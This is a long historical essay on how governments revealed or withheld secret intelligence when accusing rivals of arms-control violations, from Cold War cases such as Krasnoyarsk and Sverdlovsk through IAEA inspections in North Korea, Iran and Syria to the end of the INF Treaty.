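The administration often used drawings to show the public Soviet weapons. In 1981 the Pentagon began publishing *Soviet Military Power*, a glossy booklet with artists' pictures of Soviet missiles, shipyards and radars in place of satellite photographs. The drawings protected the satellites well because they did not reveal how sharp the original photographs were or when they were taken. But readers could not measure anything in the drawings or tell what the artist had seen from what the artist had guessed. Although the drawings looked like evidence, readers had to take them on trust as much as they would a written accusation.

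In 1984 Samuel Loring Morison, a civilian intelligence analyst for the US Navy, sent three secret KH-11 satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine that had paid him for other contributions. *Jane's* published them, and newspapers around the world reprinted them. The head of British military intelligence then retrieved the prints, and one had Morison's thumbprint on it, according to the Washington Post's *Morison Convicted of Spying, Stealing Navy Documents*.

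At Morison's trial in Baltimore in October 1985, the Justice Department argued that the pictures had shown the Soviets how capable the satellites were. But William Kampiles had already sold them the KH-11's manual, and a prosecutor confirmed in court that the satellite still worked the same way. The Washington Post's *Satellite Unchanged From Manual Bought by Soviets, U.S. Officials Say* also reported the testimony of Richard Hineman, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, who called the leak "potentially" damaging.

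The defense answered that the Soviets had learned nothing. One of its witnesses, Jeffrey Richelson, the historian of satellite secrecy, said it was well known how the KH-11 sent its pictures to Earth. According to *3 Secret Photos Called Nothing to Soviets*, Richelson had compiled three volumes of publicly available material on the satellite programs, which officials then classified Top Secret. Before the trial, the Los Angeles Times (1985) had argued that the government had already disclosed as much about its satellites as the pictures did.

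The jury convicted Morison of espionage and theft. In 1988 an appeals court upheld the verdict and rejected his argument that Congress never meant these laws to cover leaks to the press, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. The prosecutors did not have to prove that the Soviets changed anything after seeing the photographs, so the trial did not settle whether the leak did any harm.

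### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed early warning radars only on the edges of each country, facing outward, because the negotiators feared that a radar deep inside a country could guide interceptor missiles in a nationwide defense. In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. It was ten stories high, and analysts concluded that the Soviets had been building it for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space.

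The public case against the radar needed very little secret evidence, because the treaty's rule concerned where a radar stood and which way it faced. In 1985 an analysis in the Christian Science Monitor, *Krasnoyarsk radar*, concluded from these two facts alone that the radar violated the treaty. The radar was poorly aimed for tracking satellites, but it would close the last gap in Soviet early warning coverage. Arms Control Wonk (2019) recounts that Paul Warnke and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated arms agreements with the Soviets and strongly supported arms control, also called it a violation. They had no wish to help Reagan discredit arms control, so their judgment carried weight with people who doubted the administration.

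In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a satellite photograph of the site from a Swedish company that sold such images. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that the photograph appeared to support the American charge. Later that year the Soviets let a group of Americans tour the site. The newspaper's *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour might be a way for the Soviets to acknowledge a mistake without saying so.

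Soviet officials acknowledged among themselves that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty. In a note dated December 24, 1986, which George Washington University has published, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He added that the Soviets had given the Americans many explanations about tracking objects in space.

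In 1988 the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets tore the radar down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids," openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

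His admission did not confirm the more alarming American theory that the radar was meant to run a nationwide missile defense. According to Arms Control Wonk, he had told Secretary of State James Baker a month earlier that it was an early warning radar that the Soviets had put there for convenience and to save money. A sharper satellite photograph would probably not have settled the question, because it could show which way the antenna faced but not what the builders intended.

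The accusation revealed little about American intelligence sources and methods. The Soviets knew that satellites photographed Siberia, and they could neither hide a building that large nor change the direction it faced. The only useful thing they could learn was that American analysts had taken several years to notice the site.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

Checking the charge about Sverdlovsk took much longer. An anthrax epidemic broke out in this Soviet industrial city in April and May 1979. American agencies concluded that people had inhaled spores accidentally released by a military laboratory there. If the laboratory was making anthrax weapons, the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

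Outsiders had no good way to decide between the two accounts. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, outsiders did not know whether the laboratory had released a gram of spores or several kilograms, or whether fewer than 100 people had died or closer to 1,000. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and the Soviets refused to let investigators in. American secrecy was probably the smaller obstacle, because the question could be settled by learning where the victims had been and which way the wind had blown, and the Soviets controlled the city and the patients' records.

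Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was among the scientists who doubted the American account. The National Security Archive suggests that his doubts grew because the same intelligence agencies were also making the charge about yellow rain, which he was investigating and came to think was wrong. When a government asks the public to take its word, a weak charge can make people doubt its strong ones.

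After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and a team of scientists were able to investigate in Sverdlovsk. They visited in June 1992 and published *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* in 1994. They mapped where the victims had lived and worked and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died along the same line beyond the city. Contaminated meat could not explain this pattern, which matched the northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak.

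The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reports that Meselson called the finding "definitive proof" and that the team had identified the day the spores escaped. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, local pathologists had also saved autopsy samples, and international experts who examined them disproved the meat story.

A leak alone would not have proved that the Soviets had violated the convention, which allows small amounts of a germ for protective research, so the dispute over grams and kilograms mattered. Firmer proof came in 1992, when the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had run a large program to make biological weapons. The American charge was right, but independent scientists could confirm the release only after 15 years and the fall of the Soviet government.

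### Yellow rain

In a speech in Berlin on September 13, 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by fungi (Tucker, 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). Refugees from Laos had described attacks with a yellow substance that fell from the sky. The Congressional Research Service's *Yellow Rain and Related Issues* separated the question of whether anyone had used such weapons from the question of whether the Soviets were involved.

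The administration published more physical evidence for this charge than for the other two. It cited interviews with refugees and laboratory tests on samples from the places where the refugees reported attacks, so other scientists could examine the same kind of material. Meselson and others found that the yellow spots on leaves were full of pollen and identified them as wild honeybee droppings.

Bee droppings could explain the spots but not every refugee's account of illness. Scientists who later studied government records released under the Freedom of Information Act thought the events could be explained without any chemical or biological weapons other than riot-control agents. The National Security Archive describes the accusations as unsubstantiated.

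The administration included the charge in its first noncompliance report in 1984 and was still repeating it in the 1987 report, six years after Haig's speech, according to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987).

Secrecy made the charge about the Soviet role harder to challenge than the charge about the poison, because scientists could test spots on leaves but could not examine secret intelligence about who had supplied a weapon. An accuser who loses the argument over the samples can still say that the secret evidence is convincing.

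Of the three charges, yellow rain had the most physical evidence that outsiders could test, and it fared worst. The Sverdlovsk charge turned out to be right, although outsiders could not check it for more than a decade. Together, they do not support a rule that a government with a true charge will show its evidence.

### The Flight 007 tapes

The best evidence from the 1980s about the harm caused by disclosure comes from two cases unrelated to treaties. On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, an airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory with 269 people aboard. American and Japanese listening posts in northern Japan recorded the fighter pilot's radio transmissions.

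The Soviets at first denied knowing what had happened to the plane. Secretary of State George Shultz quoted the pilot as saying, "The target is destroyed." Reagan then played part of the tape on television, and Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick played it at the United Nations. On September 6 the Soviets admitted that they had shot the plane down.

The NSA history concludes that releasing the voice tapes and the flight tracking did "virtually no damage," because the Soviets had known for years what the United States could hear. The pilot had been talking on the standard Soviet air-to-ground frequency, which anyone nearby with a good receiver could pick up. This judgment deserves some trust, since the NSA had strong reason to stress the harm from disclosure.

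Kirkpatrick played the Japanese recording because it was clearer, which exposed Japan's secretive signals intelligence agency. The disclosure led to more change in Japan than in the Soviet Union. *Back in Time* (2006), an article in SIDtoday, an in-house NSA newsletter, says that the Japanese agency then received instructions that "hamstrung it" in later cases of this kind, and that the episode strained the relationship with the United States until at least the end of the Cold War. The article draws largely on Johnson's history, so it does not independently confirm that account.

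The White House's explanation for the delay in releasing the tapes also revealed Japan's role. The press secretary, Larry Speakes, said on television that the tapes were not ready and mentioned the work of getting through the Japanese language. Japan's involvement was public by the end of the day. Officials had thought about protecting the recording but had not considered what explaining the delay might reveal.

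Johnson thought the persistent White House leaks after the release did the most damage. Censors have removed his account of what those leaks revealed, so outsiders cannot assess the claim. On September 21 the CIA director, William Casey, wrote that it was time to "circle the wagons and stop talking."

The tapes also proved less than American officials said. Static had covered part of the recording, and the first American transcript left out the pilot's statement that he was firing cannon bursts. When the chief of the Soviet general staff mentioned the bursts at a press conference, an NSA linguist recognized the words, and the agency corrected its translation. Johnson concluded that Soviet ground controllers had believed they were tracking an American reconnaissance aircraft, although American officials had insisted that the Soviets could not have mistaken the airliner for a military plane.

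### The Libyan messages

On April 5, 1986, a bomb at La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers, killed an American sergeant and a Turkish woman and injured 230 people. The NSA had been reading messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin. One that it reported on March 26 showed that the embassy was planning an attack on Americans, but the messages were too vague for anyone to stop the bombing.

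The United States had tried a private protest first. Files of the East German secret police, which the Americans obtained after the Cold War, show that Libyan and East German officials met on March 26. The next day the State Department bluntly warned the East German envoy in Washington to restrain the Libyans. According to the NSA history, this convinced the East Germans that the United States had an agent in the planning group. American officials later said that there had been no human source and that all the evidence had come from technical intelligence. The protest had not revealed the intercepts, but it could have put an innocent person under suspicion.

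Reagan was much more specific when he announced American air strikes on Libya on April 14. He said that Tripoli had sent orders to the embassy on March 25, that the embassy had reported on April 4 that the attack would take place the next morning, and that it had then reported success. He called the evidence "direct," "precise" and "irrefutable."

He gave the sender, receiver, date and gist of each message, which left the Libyans with hardly anything to suspect except their own cipher. Johnson contrasted this with the Second World War, when commanders who acted on intercepts had a cover story. Some of the messages came from the East Berlin representative of an organization that the history calls al-Marafiq. On April 18 Tripoli ordered the organization's overseas posts to stop communicating in cipher.

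The order is good evidence that Libya reacted, although the NSA's own historian is the only source for it. The evidence that Reagan's speech caused the reaction is weaker. A week before the speech, *U.S. News & World Report* had published an article indicating that the United States was reading Libyan messages. More leaks followed the speech, and the United States had also just bombed Libya, which would make any government review its communications.

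Nobody outside the government can tell how much the NSA lost. In the released history, censors deleted a passage soon after the April 18 order. The NSA kept some ability to track Libya, since it later followed the movements of the Libyan intelligence officers indicted for the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103.

Reagan appears to have jeopardized a much larger operation, according to a 2020 *Washington Post* investigation by Greg Miller, cited by the blog Intel Today in *On This Day* (2024). The CIA and West German intelligence secretly controlled Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to many governments. The CIA went on using the company for decades, so this was at most a near miss.

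The NSA's own response caused some of the harm. Its leaders were already angry about newspaper reports in October 1985 that it had intercepted the calls of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. After the Libyan leaks, they considered seeking prosecutions of the press and created a special category, Spectre, for reports on terrorism. At first the agency delivered these reports only on paper, to a short list of people. Officials at the State Department and the White House complained that this was too slow, and the NSA had to loosen the rules.

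Publishing the details did not convince everyone. According to Hersh's *Target Qaddafi*, West Germany challenged the evidence and some NSA experts doubted it. Reagan had also sent envoys to tell allied leaders in person what the messages contained, and Time's *Hitting the Source* reported that the messages eventually persuaded the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. If the private briefings were enough for allied leaders, Reagan could have left the dates out of his speech, but the American public would have had less reason to believe him.

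## Giving secret intelligence to international inspectors, 1991 to 2009

A government that does not want to publish its evidence can give it to international inspectors and let them find evidence of their own. Nuclear inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and sign safeguards agreements that let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Until 1991, the inspectors looked almost entirely at what countries had chosen to declare.

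### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared reactors twice a year. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and gave inspectors sweeping rights of access. The IAEA put three professionals in charge of the nuclear work, a response that its magazine later called "perhaps too modest." Thome (1992), who served on this Action Team, recalled that it began knowing little more than inspectors had learned on those visits.

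Within months the nuclear inspectors had found secret uranium enrichment programs that had cost Iraq on the order of a billion dollars, along with documents about weapons design. Governments helped them by passing on satellite pictures and other intelligence through the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles. UNSCOM told the nuclear inspectors which sites to visit. A speaker in a training video from PNNL, an American government laboratory, called this the first time that states had given the IAEA extensive intelligence.

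That October the agency's director general, Hans Blix, asked American senators to make the arrangement permanent (*Statement by IAEA Director General Hans Blix on IAEA Inspections in Iraq*, 1991). The IAEA had about 200 inspectors for almost 1,000 installations worldwide, and they could not search whole countries blindly. Its agreements already allowed "special inspections," but it had never used one to look at an undeclared site, mainly because it had never had information pointing to such a site. Blix proposed that governments give selected intelligence to a special unit. He added that the intelligence would be useless unless inspectors could enter the sites it identified and the Security Council backed them.

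In 1991, the IAEA told its Board of Governors, the group of member governments that oversees it, that it would use secret intelligence given to it. According to former insiders quoted in LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, a government usually hands documents or files to the director general's office or the head of the safeguards department. Sometimes it invites officials to a closed briefing at its embassy instead.

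The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) calls intelligence given to inspectors "third party information" and describes it as a very small part of what the agency uses. States send the agency around 700,000 entries of nuclear accounting data a year. Specialists compare tips with those entries, inspection results, scientific papers and commercial satellite images. The IAEA acknowledges that some tips have proved credible and others have not, but gives no numbers.

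The Board approved a confidentiality system in 1997. Staff see only what their duties require and remain bound to secrecy after they leave. The safeguards department runs its own computer network, logs activity on it, and keeps classified papers in safes. Such protections encourage governments to share more intelligence, according to Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*.

Even perfectly secure storage can't keep a tip entirely secret, because the agency's first step is always to approach the country concerned. If inspectors ask about one building, the country's officials learn that somebody has noticed it. The system can still hide who noticed it and how, which is often what the supplier cares about most.

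Governments that supply intelligence may also protect themselves by degrading photographs before handing them over, which makes the photographs harder to authenticate, according to *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012). They may also insist on anonymity. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official interviewed for *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan 2026), said that the agency can use such material as a reason to ask questions but needs other evidence to justify going further.

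### Satellite pictures of North Korea

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. The agency's laboratory analysis suggested that North Korea had done so several times. Blix told the Security Council that the declared plutonium and nuclear waste were "like two gloves which don't match," so there had to be more of both (IAEA 1993). The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

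The inspectors therefore became interested in a tip about two places at the Yongbyon nuclear center that might hold the missing waste. Blix attributed it only to "a third party," which was the United States. In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited one of the places, which North Korea described as a one-story building. They saw military equipment but nothing nuclear. Satellite pictures taken during the building's construction later revealed a lower floor, since hidden by landscaping, whose layout strongly suggested waste storage. Pictures from that fall showed the second site being covered with earth. Someone had erased the road to it and planted trees and shrubs.

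North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either place. On February 9, 1993, the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, and later that month its Board met in closed session to look at the satellite pictures. The United States was now sharing them with many more governments than a few allies, though still not with the public. Because the Board included China and Libya, the Americans had to accept that some unfriendly governments would see what their satellites could do.

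The pictures persuaded the Board. Without a vote, it called on North Korea to open the sites, and on April 1 it found North Korea in violation of its safeguards agreement, with only China and Libya voting against. North Korea had announced in March that it would leave the NPT, and it said that the sites were military. According to 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023), it never gave the inspectors access to them.

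The disclosure came only months after the most revealing pictures were taken, but it's hard to see how it harmed American intelligence. North Korea had hidden the lower floor and buried the second site before the Board saw the pictures, and it could not easily do much more to conceal either. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste.

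The agency's own samples also made the pictures much more persuasive. The samples gave the Board a reason to think that the waste existed, and the pictures suggested where it was. Without the samples, the Board would have had only an American photograph of a buried building and an American opinion about its contents.

### Spying through UNSCOM and the failed case of 2003

UNSCOM depended on governments for experts, equipment and intelligence. Iraq long accused it of spying. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, in part by installing its own interception equipment in the inspectors' monitoring system without UNSCOM's leaders knowing. Some of what the Americans collected concerned Iraq's military and security services rather than banned weapons.

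The appearance of spying damaged the inspectors more than any leak of the tips they received. An inspected government can accept that inspectors get information from spies, but if it has reason to believe that the inspectors are spies, it has a respectable excuse for keeping them out. Iraq had already stopped cooperating, and the UNSCOM inspectors had left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and never went back.

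The UN replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, and put Hans Blix in charge. UNMOVIC employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments, and Blix wanted governments to give it intelligence without receiving any in return. The Washington Institute reported that UNMOVIC let only two people see incoming intelligence. The Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that the new rules on sharing intelligence and recruiting inspectors might hinder inspections.

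Even so, Blix thought he needed the intelligence. He argued that inspectors in a society as closed as Iraq's needed help from defectors and government agencies, according to the British Iraq Inquiry's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* recorded allegations that governments had not given inspectors all the intelligence they could have acted on.

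On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council an unusual amount of secret material. He played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers and displayed satellite photographs and drawings of trucks that supposedly carried laboratories for making germ weapons. The drawings were based mainly on the claims of an Iraqi in Germany code-named Curveball. German intelligence, which controlled him, had not let the CIA interview him before the war.

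After the invasion in March, American search teams found no such laboratories and no stockpiles of forbidden weapons. Curveball later admitted that he had made up his story. Rules meant to protect him as a source had also shielded his false claims from scrutiny. The Council had seen and heard a good deal of evidence but could not test the most important part, and the Americans who presented it had not tested it properly either.

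The IAEA did test one part of the case, papers from American officials that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. On March 7 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the agency, told the Security Council that the papers were fabricated. The agency had compared their format, contents and signatures with other correspondence, according to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009). ElBaradei also rejected the broader claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, less than two weeks before the war began.

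After 2003, American officials who asked foreigners to trust secret intelligence about banned weapons had to expect someone to bring up Iraq. The inspectors' standing rose because they had been right about the weapons there.

### The documents Iran could not copy

In 2004 American intelligence obtained a large set of documents about weapons research in Iran. Common Dreams (2008) reports that most were electronic files, allegedly from an Iranian researcher's stolen laptop. The documents described work on a uranium compound, tests of high explosives and a redesign of a missile's nose cone that might have let it carry a nuclear warhead. The United States briefed the IAEA on them in 2005, but inspectors did not confront Iran with the material in detail until 2008.

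Iran called the documents forgeries and asked for the originals, or at least copies. The agency only gave Iran a list and let its officials look at electronic versions. An Iranian statement, *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, said the United States had refused to let the agency hand over the documents. Iran added that it had nevertheless supplied more than 200 pages of written answers.

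ElBaradei publicly sided with Iran on this point. ElBaradei (2008) regretted in his June *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that the agency was "not authorized to provide copies to Iran." He thought the investigation would clearly benefit from releasing documents that would not help anyone build a weapon, especially those that supposedly linked the three kinds of work. In September he called on the governments that had supplied the documents to allow this.

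ElBaradei did not accept all of Iran's position. Iran had conceded that some of the names of people and organizations in the documents were correct, and he wanted it to explain which other parts were true and to give access to the people and records involved. A year later, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), the IAEA again asked for that access and again suggested that the suppliers share more with Iran.

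There were good reasons both to give Iran copies of the documents and to withhold them. With a copy, Iran could have checked a letter's reference number against its files, or shown that the supposed author was working somewhere else that year. But the same checks could have helped its security service find the leak. If a letter had gone to six offices and only one office's copy had a handwritten correction, a photocopy showing that correction would have narrowed the suspects to people with access to that copy. Readers might also have learned about warheads from some of the documents, which is a reason for secrecy unrelated to protecting sources.

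Common Dreams, whose reporting was very skeptical of the American case, emphasized that the documents lacked the security markings one would expect on secret Iranian papers. The markings might be missing because the documents were forged, or because an intelligence service removed them to protect whoever took the papers. An outsider cannot tell which, since sanitizing a document can remove the features that would prove it genuine.

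The next director general, Yukiya Amano, was less troubled by relying on such intelligence. In February 2010 American diplomats noted with approval that his first report on Iran no longer mentioned a need to give Iran the original documents, according to Arms Control Law's *More Gold from Blix on the IAEA's use of Information* (2013). In November 2011 Amano published an overview of the intelligence, which he called credible, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011). ElBaradei had kept the intelligence out of the public reports because the agency could not authenticate it. Blix thought the suppliers might be exaggerating.

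In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. That supports the gist of the documents, though not necessarily every page. Iran still had not been able to examine the evidence as a defendant would in court, and the governments that withheld it faced years of argument about forgery as a result.

### The Syrian reactor

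In the fall of 2006 American analysts identified a large building near the Euphrates River in eastern Syria as "enigmatic" and could not tell its purpose from above. In the spring of 2007 they obtained dozens of handheld photographs, some taken inside the building during construction. The photographs showed a reactor similar to the one North Korea used to make plutonium at Yongbyon. Israel bombed the building on September 6, 2007. Neither the United States nor Israel had told the IAEA about the building beforehand.

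The U.S. government told the public what it knew on April 24, 2008, more than seven months after the bombing. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) records that officials had compared the handheld photographs with satellite images until the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. They showed reporters a video with some of the photographs and a computer model of the reactor. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium and no work on a bomb.

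The officials refused to discuss sources. When asked whether another country had supplied the photographs, one said only that "we acquired the photos." But the next day the U.S. State Department's *Syria's clandestine nuclear program* (2008), a cable to every American embassy, described information from Israeli officials as conclusive and authorized diplomats to use that background when foreign governments asked.

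The officials said they had delayed disclosure because they feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate against Israel and start a wider war. They did not cite sources and methods as the reason. Now that the danger had receded, they hoped that disclosure would put pressure on North Korea, Iran and Syria. The government had briefed 22 members of Congress in September and October 2007, so it had been willing to share the secret with people it trusted to keep it, but these evidently did not include the IAEA.

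Few people could have supplied photographs taken inside a secret reactor over a period of time, so the source may have been in real danger. But Syria could have started listing suspects the morning after the bombing. By April the source's reports on that building were much less useful, and it had become harder to justify withholding the photographs from the inspectors on the grounds of protecting the source.

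Because of the delay, the inspectors lost most of the physical evidence. Syria blew up what was left of the building on October 10, covered the site with earth by the end of the month, and put up a new structure on top. ElBaradei deplored both the late information and the bombing, and said in his *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (2008) that Israel had undermined "the due process of verification." His team reached Syria in June, as UN News reported in *UN team begins work to verify Syrian nuclear reactor claim*, and had three days to examine a site the Syrians had spent months cleaning up.

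Syria denied that the building was a reactor. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, President Bashar al-Assad called it "a military site under construction." In 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor, and its Board reported Syria to the Security Council. Inspectors took almost three years to formally establish what the Americans and Israelis had known before the bombing.

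It is unclear whether an early tip to the inspectors would have led to a better outcome. Syria might have refused access, as North Korea had. It might also have rushed to load fuel, and according to the State Department cable, radioactive material would have made a military strike far more difficult. The governments that chose secrecy had reasonable grounds, but they cannot know that inspections would have failed, because they never let the inspectors try.

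### Iran's plant at Fordow

The disclosure of Iran's second enrichment plant went better. Iran was building the plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. American, British and French intelligence had watched the site for several years. In the summer of 2009 the three services prepared a joint presentation for the IAEA, but before they gave it, Iran sent the agency a short letter on September 21 about a new "pilot" plant. The services briefed the IAEA in Vienna on September 24, and the leaders of their countries made the plant public the next day.

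According to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), Iran had recently learned that others knew about the plant. The officials would not say how Iran had learned this, which of the three countries had found the plant first, or when. The Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports that the officials would have disclosed the plant early in any talks with Iran if Iran had not written its letter.

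A reporter asked why the three governments had waited so long when a half-built plant would be easier to stop than a nearly finished one. The official replied that an early disclosure would have been "a terrible mistake." A tunnel can have many uses, and the governments wanted to wait until this one could only be a centrifuge plant. Another official added that they had learned how credible such presentations had to be. This reason for delay makes sense, and it does not depend on protecting a source. If the governments had published pictures of an empty tunnel, Iran could have put something else in it and shown it to reporters.

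Waiting also had drawbacks. Russia, whose support the Americans wanted for sanctions, heard about Fordow only that week, and Hibbs says the news surprised the Russians. President Obama told Russia's president about the plant when they met on September 23, but did not mention it when he met China's president. China's government had to consider the evidence after the Americans had already begun asking for its help.

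Inspectors examined the plant on October 26 and 27. They found space for 16 groups of centrifuges, about 3,000 in all, with pipes and cables in place but no machines yet. The IAEA confirmed that the building matched what Iran now declared and was consistent with the detailed design information from member states. Anyone who doubted American intelligence could rely on the inspectors instead. In November the Board passed a resolution, circulated by the United Nations (2009), urging Iran to stop construction at once, but Iran continued.

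The date when construction began mattered legally because Iran had agreed in 2003 to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. Iran stopped honoring that rule in March 2007, though the agency held that Iran was still bound by it. Iran said that its nuclear organization had received the site only in the second half of 2007. The member states said that design work had begun in 2006, and commercial satellite images obtained by the IAEA showed construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006.

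Outsiders could also contribute to this argument. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan 2009) published a commercial picture from June 10, 2006, that showed no construction, while a picture from June 2007 did. As with the Krasnoyarsk radar, though, pictures could not show what the builders intended. Iran said that the site was first one of several shelters against attack and later became a nuclear plant. The three governments said they had information that Iran had meant the plant to be secret from the start, but they did not publish it.

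### Complaints about the arrangement

Iran and Russia have attacked the IAEA's use of intelligence in general. Russian diplomats called the agency's "information-driven safeguards" "intelligence-driven." Iran's ambassador told the Board that Western countries wanted to use the agency to enter other countries' "national security domain." An article in *Russia in Global Affairs* argues that nearly all of the Board's findings of violations rely on intelligence from third parties, even though the agency has no method for handling it that its members trust.

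These governments are not neutral, since Russia was defending a partner and Iran had hidden two enrichment plants. But most suppliers of intelligence are Western, which gives the complaint some force. The assessment that LobeLog quotes also found that the IAEA has no established process for sharing intelligence with the accused country or with the Board, so each case depends on what the supplier will allow.

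A country suspected of a violation has less need to see the evidence than a defendant in court, because the IAEA uses a tip to ask for access. If there is a building to visit or waste to sample, an innocent country can clear itself by letting inspectors in. This is harder when the evidence consists of papers about calculations and experiments from years ago. An innocent country might be unable to prove that its engineers never wrote a particular letter, and it would want to see the letter. The right to see evidence therefore matters most in cases like the one about Iran's alleged studies, where the suppliers of the intelligence allowed the least access to it.

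Intelligence services have the opposite worry, that an international organization will leak. Their best-known example does not fit very well, because the leak came from a government. In November 2012 the Associated Press published a supposedly Iranian graph with calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield. Hibbs thought the IAEA probably already had the graph and was debating whether it was genuine. But the Associated Press said that officials of a country critical of Iran's nuclear program had provided it to strengthen the case against the program. The IAEA's reputation for discretion suffered anyway.

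Acton notes that arms control agreements generally permit governments to share intelligence with inspectors, and argues that the practice should become more common and less controversial. Giving accused governments the harmless documents, as ElBaradei wanted, would probably be the easiest way to start.

### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gave inspectors the kind of access Blix had asked for. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host country must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. Through the end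 of 2024, no government had requested a challenge inspection.

Fear of exposing sources could explain part of this. A request has to name a site and give "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The accuser has some discretion over what is appropriate, but naming one workshop in one town may by itself narrow the possible sources to a few dozen people.

The other reasons seem stronger. Someone who has moved a few barrels of nerve agent in those 108 hours can pass the inspection, and the accuser will look foolish or dishonest. The accused can demand an inspection of one of the accuser's own laboratories in return. Nobody has ever requested such an inspection, so the first request would itself be a diplomatic event.

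Two cases suggest that governments hold back from seeking inspections even after accepting the risk to their sources. The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection in Syria after April 2008, when the American photographs were already public, but it never did. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy, Sergei Skripal, with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. A month later it declassified intelligence that Russia had studied how to apply nerve agents to door handles and had made small amounts of the type used in the attack. Britain asked international experts to identify the poison in Salisbury but did not ask them to inspect anything in Russia.

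## The Russian cruise missile and the end of the INF Treaty, 2008 to 2019

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. They also inspected each other's missile sites until May 2001. When Russia began testing a new cruise missile in 2008, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to assess it.

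The dispute over that missile lasted until the treaty ended in August 2019. American officials disclosed what they knew in steps, and they first briefed Congress seven years before they publicly explained how Russia had cheated.

### Two tests that each looked legal

The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let a country test them on land from a fixed launcher used only for testing. A long flight from a fixed launcher therefore did not prove a violation.

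On November 30, 2018, Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats explained how Russia had used this rule. According to the text his office released, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first flew the missile "well over" 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could reach banned ranges from a vehicle. Russia was developing other, legal cruise missiles at the same test site, and Coats thought it had counted on them to hide the violation.

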